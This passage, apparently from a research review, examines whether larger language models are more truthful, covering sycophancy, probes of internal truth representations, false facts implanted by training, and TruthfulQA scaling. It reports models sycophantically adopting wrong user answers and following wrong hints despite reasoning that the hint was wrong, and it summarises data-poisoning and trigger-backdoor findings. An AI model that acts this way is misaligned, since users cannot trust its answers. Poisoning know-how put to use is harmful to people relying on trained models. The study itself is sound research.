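Wan and colleagues suggest that larger models are more easily misled because they make better use of material in the prompt. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) provide evidence in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that sycophancy is connected to the use of context. They tested four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on multiple-choice questions and attributed wrong answers to different sources. Experts and reference works swayed the models more than the user did, and a source swayed them more when the prompt gave it a better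 record of accuracy.

A model that resists the user may also resist useful corrections. In a test where half of the user's suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5.

Shapira and colleagues also found that sycophancy and responsiveness to correct information depend on some of the same parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, setting to zero 1,000 parameters that supported sycophantic answers reduced sycophancy and left general abilities largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to correct information from reliable sources.

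None of these experiments tested the effect of model size. The factual size sweep shows that the two abilities do not always go together. In most of the model families in that sweep, larger models rejected more incorrect opinions and accepted more correct ones.

Tuning is the other common explanation for sycophancy, since people may reward answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can grow even when the training examples are neutral. In its experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, sycophancy rose with the number of pairs.

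Tuning can't fully explain the early trend, because agreement also rose with size in the PaLM base models. Preference training also doesn't necessarily affect larger models more. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), DPO increased sycophancy less in OLMo 3 32B than in smaller OLMo models, although one of those, the 13B model, came from an earlier generation.

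Tuning can hide the effect of size when researchers compare models from different generations. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives scores for resistance to sycophancy in five Qwen models. Within a generation, the larger model scored higher. Qwen3.5 scored 2.6 at 2B and 6.4 at 4B, and Qwen2.5 scored 13.7 at 7B and 19.3 at 14B. But Qwen3-4B scored 13.1, about twice the score of the newer Qwen3.5-4B. Similarly, *SyPS* (2026) reports that a 70B Llama model was the least sensitive to social cues, while models between 7B and 14B differed widely.

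Ceiling effects account for the shallow sycophancy slope in the maths experiment, and floor effects can make a weak model look robust. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models followed wrong hints more often on hard maths problems, where GPT-3.5 never did. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed them in 24% to 32% of cases. The researchers argue that a model must be able to construct a justification for a wrong answer, and that GPT-3.5 could not do this on the hard problems.

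The evidence for that reversal is thin because it rests on only eight failures and includes no comparison of sizes within a model family. In those failures, the stronger model worked out the correct answer in its written reasoning and noted that the hint was wrong, but still gave the hinted answer.

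## Changes of wording and changes of meaning: outputs and internal representations across sizes

The experiments on hints and social pressure add something misleading to the prompt. Researchers can also change the question itself, either superficially, by misspelling a word, or in meaning, by adding a word such as "not". If larger models were more robust only to misspellings, that would be weak evidence that they are more truthful.

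Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made both kinds of change and tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The task was grade-school maths, so their results concern reasoning and not the recall of stored facts. The researchers had GPT-4o make small edits to the problems, then checked whether each problem was still solvable and whether its right answer had changed. They made 13 kinds of edit, with about 100 problems for each, and scored the models with this formula:

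$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if the model solves the original problem *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and $m_i$ is defined the same way for the edited problem. A lower score means a more stable model. The score counts changes in both directions, so it differs from an accuracy drop. On 100 problems, a model that solves five only in their original form and five others only in their edited form scores 10, although its accuracy is the same on both versions.

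| Edit | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Active to passive voice | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Word swapped for a synonym, a broader or narrower term, an idiom or a made-up word | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Casual style | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |
| Average of all 12 edits except negation | 9.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that scaling improves robustness only to superficial changes. The word-swap results don't fit this well. The researchers class word swaps as changes of meaning, but scaling improved robustness to them as much as to spelling changes.

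Negation also differs from the other edits in that it often changes the right answer. If Sam eats three of the eggs in the original problem and none in the edited one, more eggs are left over in the edited one. The researchers suspect that models partly remember the original problems and fail to adjust. If so, handling negation takes nearly the opposite skill from resisting interference, because the model should give up its original answer instead of keeping it, as it should when given a false hint.

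The contrast between negation and the other edits also depends on whether improvement is measured in points or percentages. From 8B to 70B, the negation score fell by 5 points, or 23%, while the other scores fell by an average of 6.8 points, or 69%. With only 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval for negation runs from 15 to 31 at 8B and from 11 to 26 at 70B, so the true improvement could be large or zero. Negation more clearly remains a problem at 405B, where its score is about four times the average for the other edits. Scores did not improve overall from 70B to 405B. Seven of the 13 rose and two fell, mostly by amounts too small to interpret.

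Training models to reason at length may help more than size here. On the same negation test, GPT-5 scored 7 and DeepSeek R1 scored 9, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both scored 15. But when the researchers negated parts of written instructions instead of maths problems, the two reasoning models scored 23, about the same as the others.

Increasing model size helped far more in Fouilhé and colleagues' test with "The capital of Poland is not London", where a model only had to disregard the named city. In a maths problem, a model has to use the changed fact in the rest of the calculation.

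### How a probe separates true from false statements

When rewording leads a model to a wrong answer, the model may have failed to recognize the fact in its new form, or recognized it but failed to use it. Researchers examine the model's internal states to tell these cases apart. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* for ten models from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo and OLMo 2 families.

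A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Haller and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of many true and false statements. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to tell the true statements from the false ones. Their linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, and their non-linear probe is a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns.

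They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Their third method, P(True), uses the model's output and needs no training. After six examples, the prompt presents a statement and asks whether it is (A) correct or (B) incorrect. If the model gives these letters the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the statement's score is

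$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

The researchers then altered the statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating them, translating them into French or Spanish, or using the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They trained and tested a new probe on each altered version. A probe trained only on clean sentences might fail on misspelled ones because it had learned the wrong pattern. If a probe trained on misspelled sentences also fails, the more likely explanation is that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations themselves.

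To put all the alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. For a statement of *N* tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(u_i \mid u_{<i}) \right)$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. Since models learn to predict their training text, high perplexity suggests wording unlike that text. The researchers could check this for OLMo because its training data is public. Across 12 versions of one dataset, OLMo's perplexity was higher where the phrases were rarer in its training data (correlation −0.69).

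Each version of a dataset then gives one point on a graph, with average perplexity on the horizontal axis and AUC on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line, β, shows how fast separation degrades as wording becomes less familiar. A more negative slope means faster degradation.

For Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple unaltered statements and lost accuracy as perplexity rose. Even on the exam questions that the model answered correctly, the separation of true from false statements degraded about as fast as on the full set. Similarly, a fake consensus could change answers that had been perfectly self-consistent.

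### The steep slope of Llama 3.1 70B

Haller and colleagues found the steepest slope in their largest model. The table shows the slopes for simple true and false statements.

| Llama model | Non-linear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |

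From 8B to 70B, both probes' slopes became steeper on all four datasets, while P(True)'s slope became flatter on three of them. The larger model is therefore more brittle when judged by its activations, but slightly more robust when judged by its answers.

The researchers left the 1B model out of their size comparison because its AUC on unaltered statements was 0.59, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the others. A starting score that low could make the model look robust. The 1B model's P(True) slope of −0.12 fits this explanation, but its non-linear slope is steeper than those of the 3B and 8B models. With the 1B model included, the non-linear slopes first flatten as size increases, then become much steeper.

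Other families show no such jump. The non-linear slope was −0.68 for OLMo 2 7B and −0.62 for OLMo 2 13B, a difference well within the margin of error. For Gemma 3, it went from −0.07 at 4B to −0.17 at 12B, with a standard error of 0.07 on each. The evidence that larger models have more brittle internal representations therefore comes mostly from one model.

Comparing slopes between models is also risky because each model's perplexity comes from its own predictions. In an invented example, typos lower the AUC from 0.95 to 0.55 in both a small and a large model. The small model's perplexity rises from 20 to 120, and the large model's from 10 to 60. The slopes are then

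$$\frac{0.55 - 0.95}{120 - 20} = -0.004 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.55 - 0.95}{60 - 10} = -0.008$$

The large model looks twice as brittle, although both models lost the same amount of separation on the same sentences. Standardizing perplexity within each model would remove this difference. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardized, but it is unclear what scaling they used, because their slopes reach −5.30 and the slope of such a line can't go below −1 when both variables are standardized. Comparing the models' AUC on the same misspelled sentences would avoid this scaling problem.

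The same weakness affects another of their results. They report that topics with more familiar wording were no more robust, and infer that larger training corpora may not be enough to produce robust knowledge. But a topic that starts with low perplexity may also cover a narrower range of perplexity, which would make its slope steeper. Question length could also matter. World history had one of the steepest slopes, and its questions were more than ten times as long as those in sociology, which degraded far less.

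Differences in perplexity can't explain why the probes and P(True) disagree about the 70B model, because both use the same perplexity values within a model. The non-linear probe's slope was about two thirds as steep as P(True)'s in the 8B model and about four times as steep in the 70B model.

One explanation is that the probes missed information the 70B model still had. A model computes its answers from its activations, so if its answers still separate misspelled true statements from misspelled false ones, the difference must be present somewhere in those activations. A probe's failure shows only that this kind of probe did not find the difference where the researchers looked.

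For every model except the 1B, Haller and colleagues examined layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, the eighth from last and the last. These cover the second half of the 8B model, which has 32 layers, but leave out everything between layers 28 and 73 of the 70B model, which has 80. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used layer 20 of a later 70B Llama model for statements about cities but layer 40 for statements about medicines, because true statements were easiest to separate at those layers. Layer 40 is among those Haller and colleagues left out, so the omission could matter for some kinds of fact. They also chose the best layer using unaltered statements, and a different one might work better for misspelled text.

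A probe can also score well on negated statements even if the model's activations take no account of the word "not". Negating the statements did not lower either probe's AUC in Llama 3.1 8B, but it noticeably lowered P(True)'s. This doesn't establish that the model understands negation internally and fails to apply it when answering. Every statement in that version was negated, so a new probe could learn to detect whether the un-negated claim was true and output the opposite. P(True) can't be reversed in this way, because (A) always means "correct".

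### True statements after a hundred invented ones

Dies and colleagues compared answers and probes in P-StaT, a test closer to belief-level interference. They asked 21 models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 statements of one kind. Some lists contained invented statements with randomly generated names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others contained statements from fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean.

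The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model first accepted and then no longer accepted:

$$\text{retraction rate} = \frac{\text{true statements accepted before but not after}}{\text{true statements accepted before}}$$

For city locations, the median share of correct judgements that models withdrew was 0.51 to 0.53 after invented statements and 0.17 to 0.27 after fictional ones. The invented statements were about places that do not exist, and they did not contradict the judgements that models withdrew.

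The researchers attribute the difference to familiarity, which they estimated from the average probability a model gave to the key names in each kind of statement. In the Qwen2.5 7B base model, this average was 0.217 for true city statements, 0.162 for fictional ones and 0.021 for invented ones.

Changing an answer to "neither true nor false" counts as a retraction, so a retraction does not mean that the model now believes something false. After a hundred lines about nonexistent places, a model might reasonably guess that the questions concern an imaginary world. The answers were also unreliable before the models read any list. The counts in an earlier version of the study, which covered 16 models, imply that they accepted only about 61% of true city statements at that point.

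The 21 models include Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 72B, but Dies and colleagues present each model's retraction rates only as charts and do not analyse them by size. They do give familiarity figures for each model. For city statements, the average probability of the key names rose from 0.217 in the 7B Qwen2.5 base model to 0.231 in the 72B when the statements were true, and fell from 0.021 to 0.018 when they were invented. The invented names were about equally unfamiliar to models of every size, but these figures don't show whether the larger models kept more of their answers.

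### Probes that never saw the interference

On the same city statements, Dies and colleagues found median retraction rates below 0.02 with their main probe. The models did not read the list of 100 statements in the probe test, so the experiment doesn't show that they still represented the facts as true internally while their answers changed.

The researchers instead used stored activations from statements that the models had read one at a time. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many real truths it no longer classified as true. The rate was low, so the boundary around "true" can expand to include invented statements without excluding many real truths. The effect of putting the list in the prompt on a model's activations remains untested.

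The low rate also depends on the probe. As a control, the researchers relabelled random numbers, rather than invented statements, as true. The main probe then stopped classifying 1.8% of the true city statements and 3.9% of the true word definitions as true. For a simpler probe, which relies on the average activations of each group, the figures were 32% and 73%. The researchers reasonably attribute these larger losses to a fault in the simpler probe, since random numbers can shift an average a long way. But the main probe's stability may also come partly from its design. Its boundary depends on the cases closest to that boundary, so adding distant points changes little.

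Even the main probe's results have varied between versions of the study. Relabelling invented statements lost 32.7% of the true word definitions in the earlier version and 4.1% in the version with 21 models.

### If the internal state were stable

A direct test would record a model's activations for a true statement while the interfering text is still in the prompt, then apply a probe trained beforehand without that text. If the probe still classified the statement about Surat's location as true even though the model's answer had changed, the model would still contain the fact, but its answer would not reflect it. In that case, storing more facts in a larger model would not obviously help, and training that changes how a model answers might work better.

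Such a result would also matter for honesty. If we treat the probe's output as evidence of what the model believes, a model that gave a different answer would be contradicting its own belief, and developers could use the probe to flag the answer. If the activations changed along with the answer, the probe would not flag it, even though the answer would be just as wrong.

However, a probe may respond to something that tends to accompany truth, such as how often two names appear together in training text. It may also pick up information that the model does not use when it answers. Researchers can test whether the model uses this information by shifting the activations in the direction that the probe associates with truth and checking whether the answer changes. Without such a test at several sizes in one model family, a difference in probe accuracy between sizes is weak evidence about how size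 affects the model's beliefs.

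## False facts added during training: whether larger models absorb them more readily

Nearly all the experiments so far changed only the model's prompt. Training on false statements changes the knowledge stored in its parameters. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn a falsehood this way, even if its knowledge of true facts is also harder to change.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared false facts in the prompt with false facts learned in training. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers gave one copy of Llama 3.3 70B persuasive instructions asserting the false fact, and trained another copy on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated it as true. Both copies generally used such facts in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then told each copy that its recent training had included something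 false, and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted copy often returned to the true fact, while the trained copy mostly kept the false one. The trained copy also usually kept the false fact through a four-turn debate with another model, except for some very implausible ones, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

### Qwen2.5 models trained further on false answers

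In *Layer of Truth* (2025), Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used continual pre-training, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. They paired each of 52 well-established facts with a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille being the capital of France. The new text consisted entirely of statements of these facts, written in styles such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and the researchers varied the share that gave the false version. They questioned the models in several formats and classified the answers as correct, false or ambiguous.

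| False share of the training statements | False answers across the four sizes |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the 7B model |

Model size made little difference at any share. The 7B model gave the most false answers, but its lead could be due to chance. With only 52 facts, a rate near 60% has a standard error of roughly 7 points.

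The share of false text mattered far more than model size. When one in ten statements was false, the 3B model gave 8% false answers and 64% correct ones, so about 11% of its definite answers were false. When half the statements were false, between 35% and 50% of definite answers were false across the four sizes. The models therefore roughly reproduced the proportions in their training text, and for a typical fact, false answers seem to outnumber correct ones only once at least half the statements are false.

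The abstracts of *Layer of Truth* are more alarming than its results. The paper's main abstract states that 50% to 100% false text flips over 55% of answers, but at 50%, at most 33% of answers flipped. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 workshop version states that "flips occur with minimal poisoned exposure".

The experiment's training text also differs from that of an ordinary update. In the 10% condition, the other 90% of the statements were true versions of the same facts, so there were about nine corrections for each falsehood. In a real update, most of the text concerns other subjects and might not correct a false claim. The experiment can't show how many false statements it would take to make a model replace a true fact with a false one in that case.

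Churina and colleagues also tested how easily they could undo the change. They copied activations from an unaffected version of the model into the retrained one at a single layer, and measured how far this moved its preference back towards the right answer. At the most effective layers, the average shift was about 4.3 in log-probability in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 0.5B. In both models the repair worked less well where the false preference was strong, and this correlation was stronger in the 3B (−0.74, against −0.58). The researchers suggest that size stabilizes whichever answer the model comes to prefer, true or false. But a stronger correlation doesn't mean that repair fails more often, and two model sizes are weak evidence for such a general claim.

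The retraining also damaged general abilities. The researchers blame the false content, but the narrowness of the training text is a more likely cause. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the 3B model's average score fell by 12 to 16 points after training on falsehoods, and by 15 to 17 points by the later checkpoints of a control run on text without them. The 7B model lost 21 to 27 points, but the researchers ran no control at that size.

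### Invented facts in OLMo-2 models

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, provide better evidence that larger models learn more from the same text. They trained OLMo-2 models with 179 million, 546 million, 1.5 billion and 2.7 billion parameters from scratch. To save computation, they ran ten experiments at once by altering 1.8% of the training data. They report that the effects of the inserted material generally grew with model size.

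Only one of the ten was designed to test how models acquire factual knowledge. The inserted text described fictitious but realistic entities, and the researchers later asked the models questions about them. The 1.5B model answered 25% of the questions correctly. Smaller models trained on the same text did worse, although the 179M model could still answer some.

In a related experiment, the researchers inserted questions from standard tests, with their correct answers, into the training data. This also raised larger models' test scores more. The 1.5B model's scores rose by about 1 percentage point on questions inserted 4 times and 19 points on those inserted 144 times.

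The fictitious facts didn't contradict anything the models had already learned. Larger models were better at learning them, but this doesn't show that a larger model would be quicker to replace a true fact with a false one.

### Implanted facts in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of different sizes. These facts contradicted existing knowledge. Two were obviously false, two were subtle technical errors, and two concerned recent events.

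Larger models held the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. On open questions, size made little difference because most models already gave the false answer nearly every time. Larger models favoured the false fact more on multiple-choice questions and when asked to pick the likelier of two full descriptions, one of the true version and one of the false. The researchers suspect that larger models generalize better from small amounts of training data.

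The study's closest test of whether implanted facts survive challenge better in larger models is the side-by-side reading of both versions, which is a mild challenge. The debates and the appeals to first principles used the 70B model. Longer reasoning didn't help models recover the truth either. In Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect, and the model rarely changed its answer partway through.

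The trend is based on only six facts. The researchers also developed their method on Llama 3 70B, the open model with the strongest false beliefs, so the method may suit that model particularly well.

### Repeating a false capital and acting on it

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found nearly the opposite when they tested whether models act on a false fact. They trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched copies on the same text with the true capitals. Each model then played a game with eight city cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted the answers. One wrong answer doesn't change which card the rule picks.

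The table gives results after 1,000 false statements per country. The last two columns compare each model with its truthfully trained copy.

| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Increase in false picks | Loss of accuracy in the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100% | 14.4 points | 22.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 4.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 3.1 points | 3.8 points |
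| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 4.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.7 points | 7.4 points |

On direct questions, all five models appeared to have absorbed the falsehood almost completely. But in the game, the larger Qwen models mostly answered as if the capital were still Paris. The comparison between the two Llama models is less clear, because the 8B model made fewer false picks but lost slightly more accuracy.

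Differences in skill at the game probably explain part of the trend in Qwen. Even after truthful training, the 0.5B model picked the right card only 56.5% of the time, compared with about 90% for the other two, and a model that is often uncertain is easier to shift to a wrong card. The difference between the 1.5B and 3B models is well within the variation between training runs.

The larger Qwen model also showed no sign of learning the false statements faster. After 500 statements per country instead of 1,000, the 0.5B and 1.5B models each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 cases.

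The training text may explain why these results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models used false facts widely. Tian and Rizoiu built their statements from templates, while Slocum and colleagues used many kinds of document that included the false fact's implications. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, more varied documents hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but made the models use the false fact much more in related reasoning. A larger model may learn little more than the wording of an isolated false sentence, but rely much more on a false claim when it appears across varied, coherent text.

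### Contradictory training data

A model trained from scratch has no true fact to defend, so one can ask whether it comes to favour the truth when its training data disagree. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on maths problems in which half the solutions were correct and half were wrong. The measure was the probability of the correct solution as a share of the total for all the solutions considered:

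$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here *c* is the probability the model assigns to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it assigns to all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

When the errors were random, models from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters scored between 54.5% and 56.8%, with no upward trend. When all the errors followed one false rule, scores stayed between 49.3% and 50.7%. Random errors are unpredictable, but a model can learn a consistent false rule as easily as the true one. The one exception was a rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, where a model with 86 million parameters scored 55.6%.

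These are small models trained on artificial maths, but the result fits the near-proportional answers in *Layer of Truth*, where each fact also had a single false alternative. Popular misconceptions tend to be consistent too. Larger models were no better at rejecting a consistent falsehood in either experiment.

### Whether data quality matters more at larger sizes

If larger models learn from fewer examples, the same number of false documents could harm them more than smaller models. Earlier work on deliberately corrupted training data gave mixed support for this. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that in some settings larger models overwrite their knowledge more quickly. *PoisonBench* (2024) reports that larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen2.5 family but more robust in Yi-1.5.

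*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed nearly the same number of bad examples to pick up an unwanted behaviour, although the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The share of bad data needed therefore fell to about a twentieth. For example, if one document in 10,000 was enough for the smallest model, one in 200,000 would be enough for the largest.

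The larger models needed about as many bad examples as the smaller ones, so the result doesn't show that they learned more from each one. It also concerns behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which ordinary text does little to contradict. Many true statements contradict a false claim about the capital of France, and a larger training set contains more of them. For well-known facts, the ratio of true to false statements probably matters more than the number of false ones. *Layer of Truth* can't settle this, because the ratio and the number changed together.

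The argument is stronger for rare facts. Suppose a fact appears in only five training documents, and three of them repeat the same error. A small model may learn nothing from so few examples and give a different answer each time, while a large model may learn the majority version and repeat the error consistently. Rare facts make up more of what a model learns as it grows, so errors in their sources should matter more with size. Larger models should also learn more readily from true statements that developers add about these facts. The results for fictitious entities in OLMo-2 fit this reasoning, but none of these experiments varied both model size and the share of false statements for rare facts.

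Correcting false facts afterwards may be a poor substitute for clean data. Tian and Rizoiu further trained models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones, this time on the true capitals. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Copies that had never learned the false capitals picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same extra training. Models that had originally seen the false statements alongside true ones reached 82.7% after correction. Tian and Rizoiu did not compare model sizes in this experiment, so it is unknown whether larger models recover better.

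## Truthfulness tests without interference, and what current models add

In those training experiments, researchers planted false facts, but ordinary web text already contains many popular errors that a model can learn. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat such errors. It has 817 questions, on subjects from health to conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the 350-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that a mirror reflects light and that you can't see anything if you smash it, while the 175-billion-parameter version replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

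The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access answered a sample of 250 questions, and 94% of those answers were truthful. In three of the four model families, the largest model was the least truthful. The table shows the results for GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

| GPT-3 size | True | Informative | True and informative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
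| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" qualifies. From 350M to 175B parameters, the share of answers that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, which more than accounts for the decline in truthfulness. The larger models did not give fewer answers that were both true and informative, and among informative answers, the share that were true stayed between 19% and 22%.

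The same caution applies to the 58%, which came from the 175B model with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Vagueness is a less likely explanation for the multiple-choice version, where a model doesn't write its own answer. There the score is the probability a model gives to the true answers as a share of the total for all the answers on offer:

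$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum p(\text{true answers})}{\sum p(\text{true answers}) + \sum p(\text{false answers})}$$

Larger models did worse on this measure too. The 6B model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 12% less truthful than the 125M model, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

### Why imitation could favour errors

Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of false answers. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it had not learned multiplication well enough. The answer about the mirror is what they call an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is likely in the training text. Better learning should fix mistakes like the multiplication error but make imitative falsehoods more common.

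Suppose 60% of texts that answer the mirror question mention bad luck. A small model that has learned little about mirrors might give the superstition a probability of 10%, while a model that predicted the text perfectly would give it 60%. Lin and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at each step, so the second model would probably mention bad luck every time.

How the researchers selected the questions could also explain this result. They arrived at 437 of them by discarding questions that GPT-3 175B consistently answered correctly, which makes that model look worse relative to smaller ones. The trend is weaker but still present in the other 380 questions, which they wrote without testing them on the model. GPT-3's average truth score on these, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.378 at 350M, 0.258 at 6.7B and 0.284 at 175B. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, fell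 from 0.384 at 125M to 0.287 at 6B.

Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these controls, so unusual phrasing can't explain the trend. They concluded that scaling alone was less promising than fine-tuning with a training objective other than imitating web text, but they expected prompts and fine-tuning to help larger models more.

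### How the trend fared

Scores on the multiple-choice version soon began to rise again at the largest sizes. Lin and colleagues report this in a later appendix for Anthropic's models, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's 280B Gopher. But these developers had changed more than size. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, and without that training the inverse trend returned. OpenAI had tuned InstructGPT on human preferences. DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), it also showed the model all the answer options together, whereas Lin and colleagues scored each answer separately.

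*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) gives cleaner evidence that size alone can reverse such a trend, though on other tasks. Wei, Kim and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks from a contest to find tasks where larger models do worse. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again. Four tasks still got worse with size, and one improved throughout.

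Their suggested explanation is a "distractor task" that medium-sized models have learned to do but can't yet ignore. One contest task tells a model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of 998+109. The right answer is 9. A model that does the sum gets 1107 and answers 1, while a model that can't add isn't distracted by the sum. If the same idea applies to TruthfulQA, the distractor is repeating what people usually say, and a large enough model would distinguish that from the actual task of answering truthfully. Wei, Kim and colleagues call the explanation speculative and did not test it.

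A U-shaped curve also doesn't mean that the largest model does well. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that on three of the U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. It also expects that as models grow, they will keep becoming more prone to obey instructions hidden in the text they are processing. A model that follows instructions better is likely to follow those too.

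Comparisons published in 2026 of models within the same family mostly show truthfulness rising with size. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models from three families on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose with each increase in model size in all three families, and in Qwen2.5 it went from 22.4% at 0.5B parameters to 78.5% at 14B.

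Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version of the test that the study used. This was a serious flaw, because a model that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before running any model, which cut that score to 24.8%. Earlier scores based on answer letters may be too high for models that favour the first option if the options weren't shuffled.

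How strong the trend looks still depends on the scoring method. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to each answer after the question, without showing the options together. This is close to a direct measure of imitation. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% this way, against 51% in Shen's test, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 40%, against 69%. The Llama score fell from 33% at 1B to 29% at 8B, while the Qwen score rose from 31% at 1.5B to 40% at 7B. They estimated that a difference must be about 8 points to be significant, so the Llama decline may be noise. Still, as models grow, they seem to improve more reliably at recognizing the truth in a list than at assigning true answers a higher probability than popular ones.

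Armstrong and colleagues then looked for signs of truthfulness in the models' activations. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from those for the right answer, then averaged the differences across questions to get a single direction. Choosing the answer whose activations lay furthest along this direction raised TruthfulQA scores to between 72% and 81%. In Qwen2.5, the score rose from 72.5% at 1.5B parameters to 81.2% at 7B.

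They infer that the models represent correctness better than their outputs show. But true answers in TruthfulQA often share a style, as in "Nothing in particular happens if you crack your knuckles", and a method could learn to favour that style from 50 examples. Consistent with this, a direction they derived from school science questions added only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA in the three smaller models, while a direction derived from TruthfulQA itself added 38 to 45.

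### Stated confidence barely changes with size

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. Shen asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer, and compared this with its accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the distance between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

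$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The table gives the TruthfulQA results.

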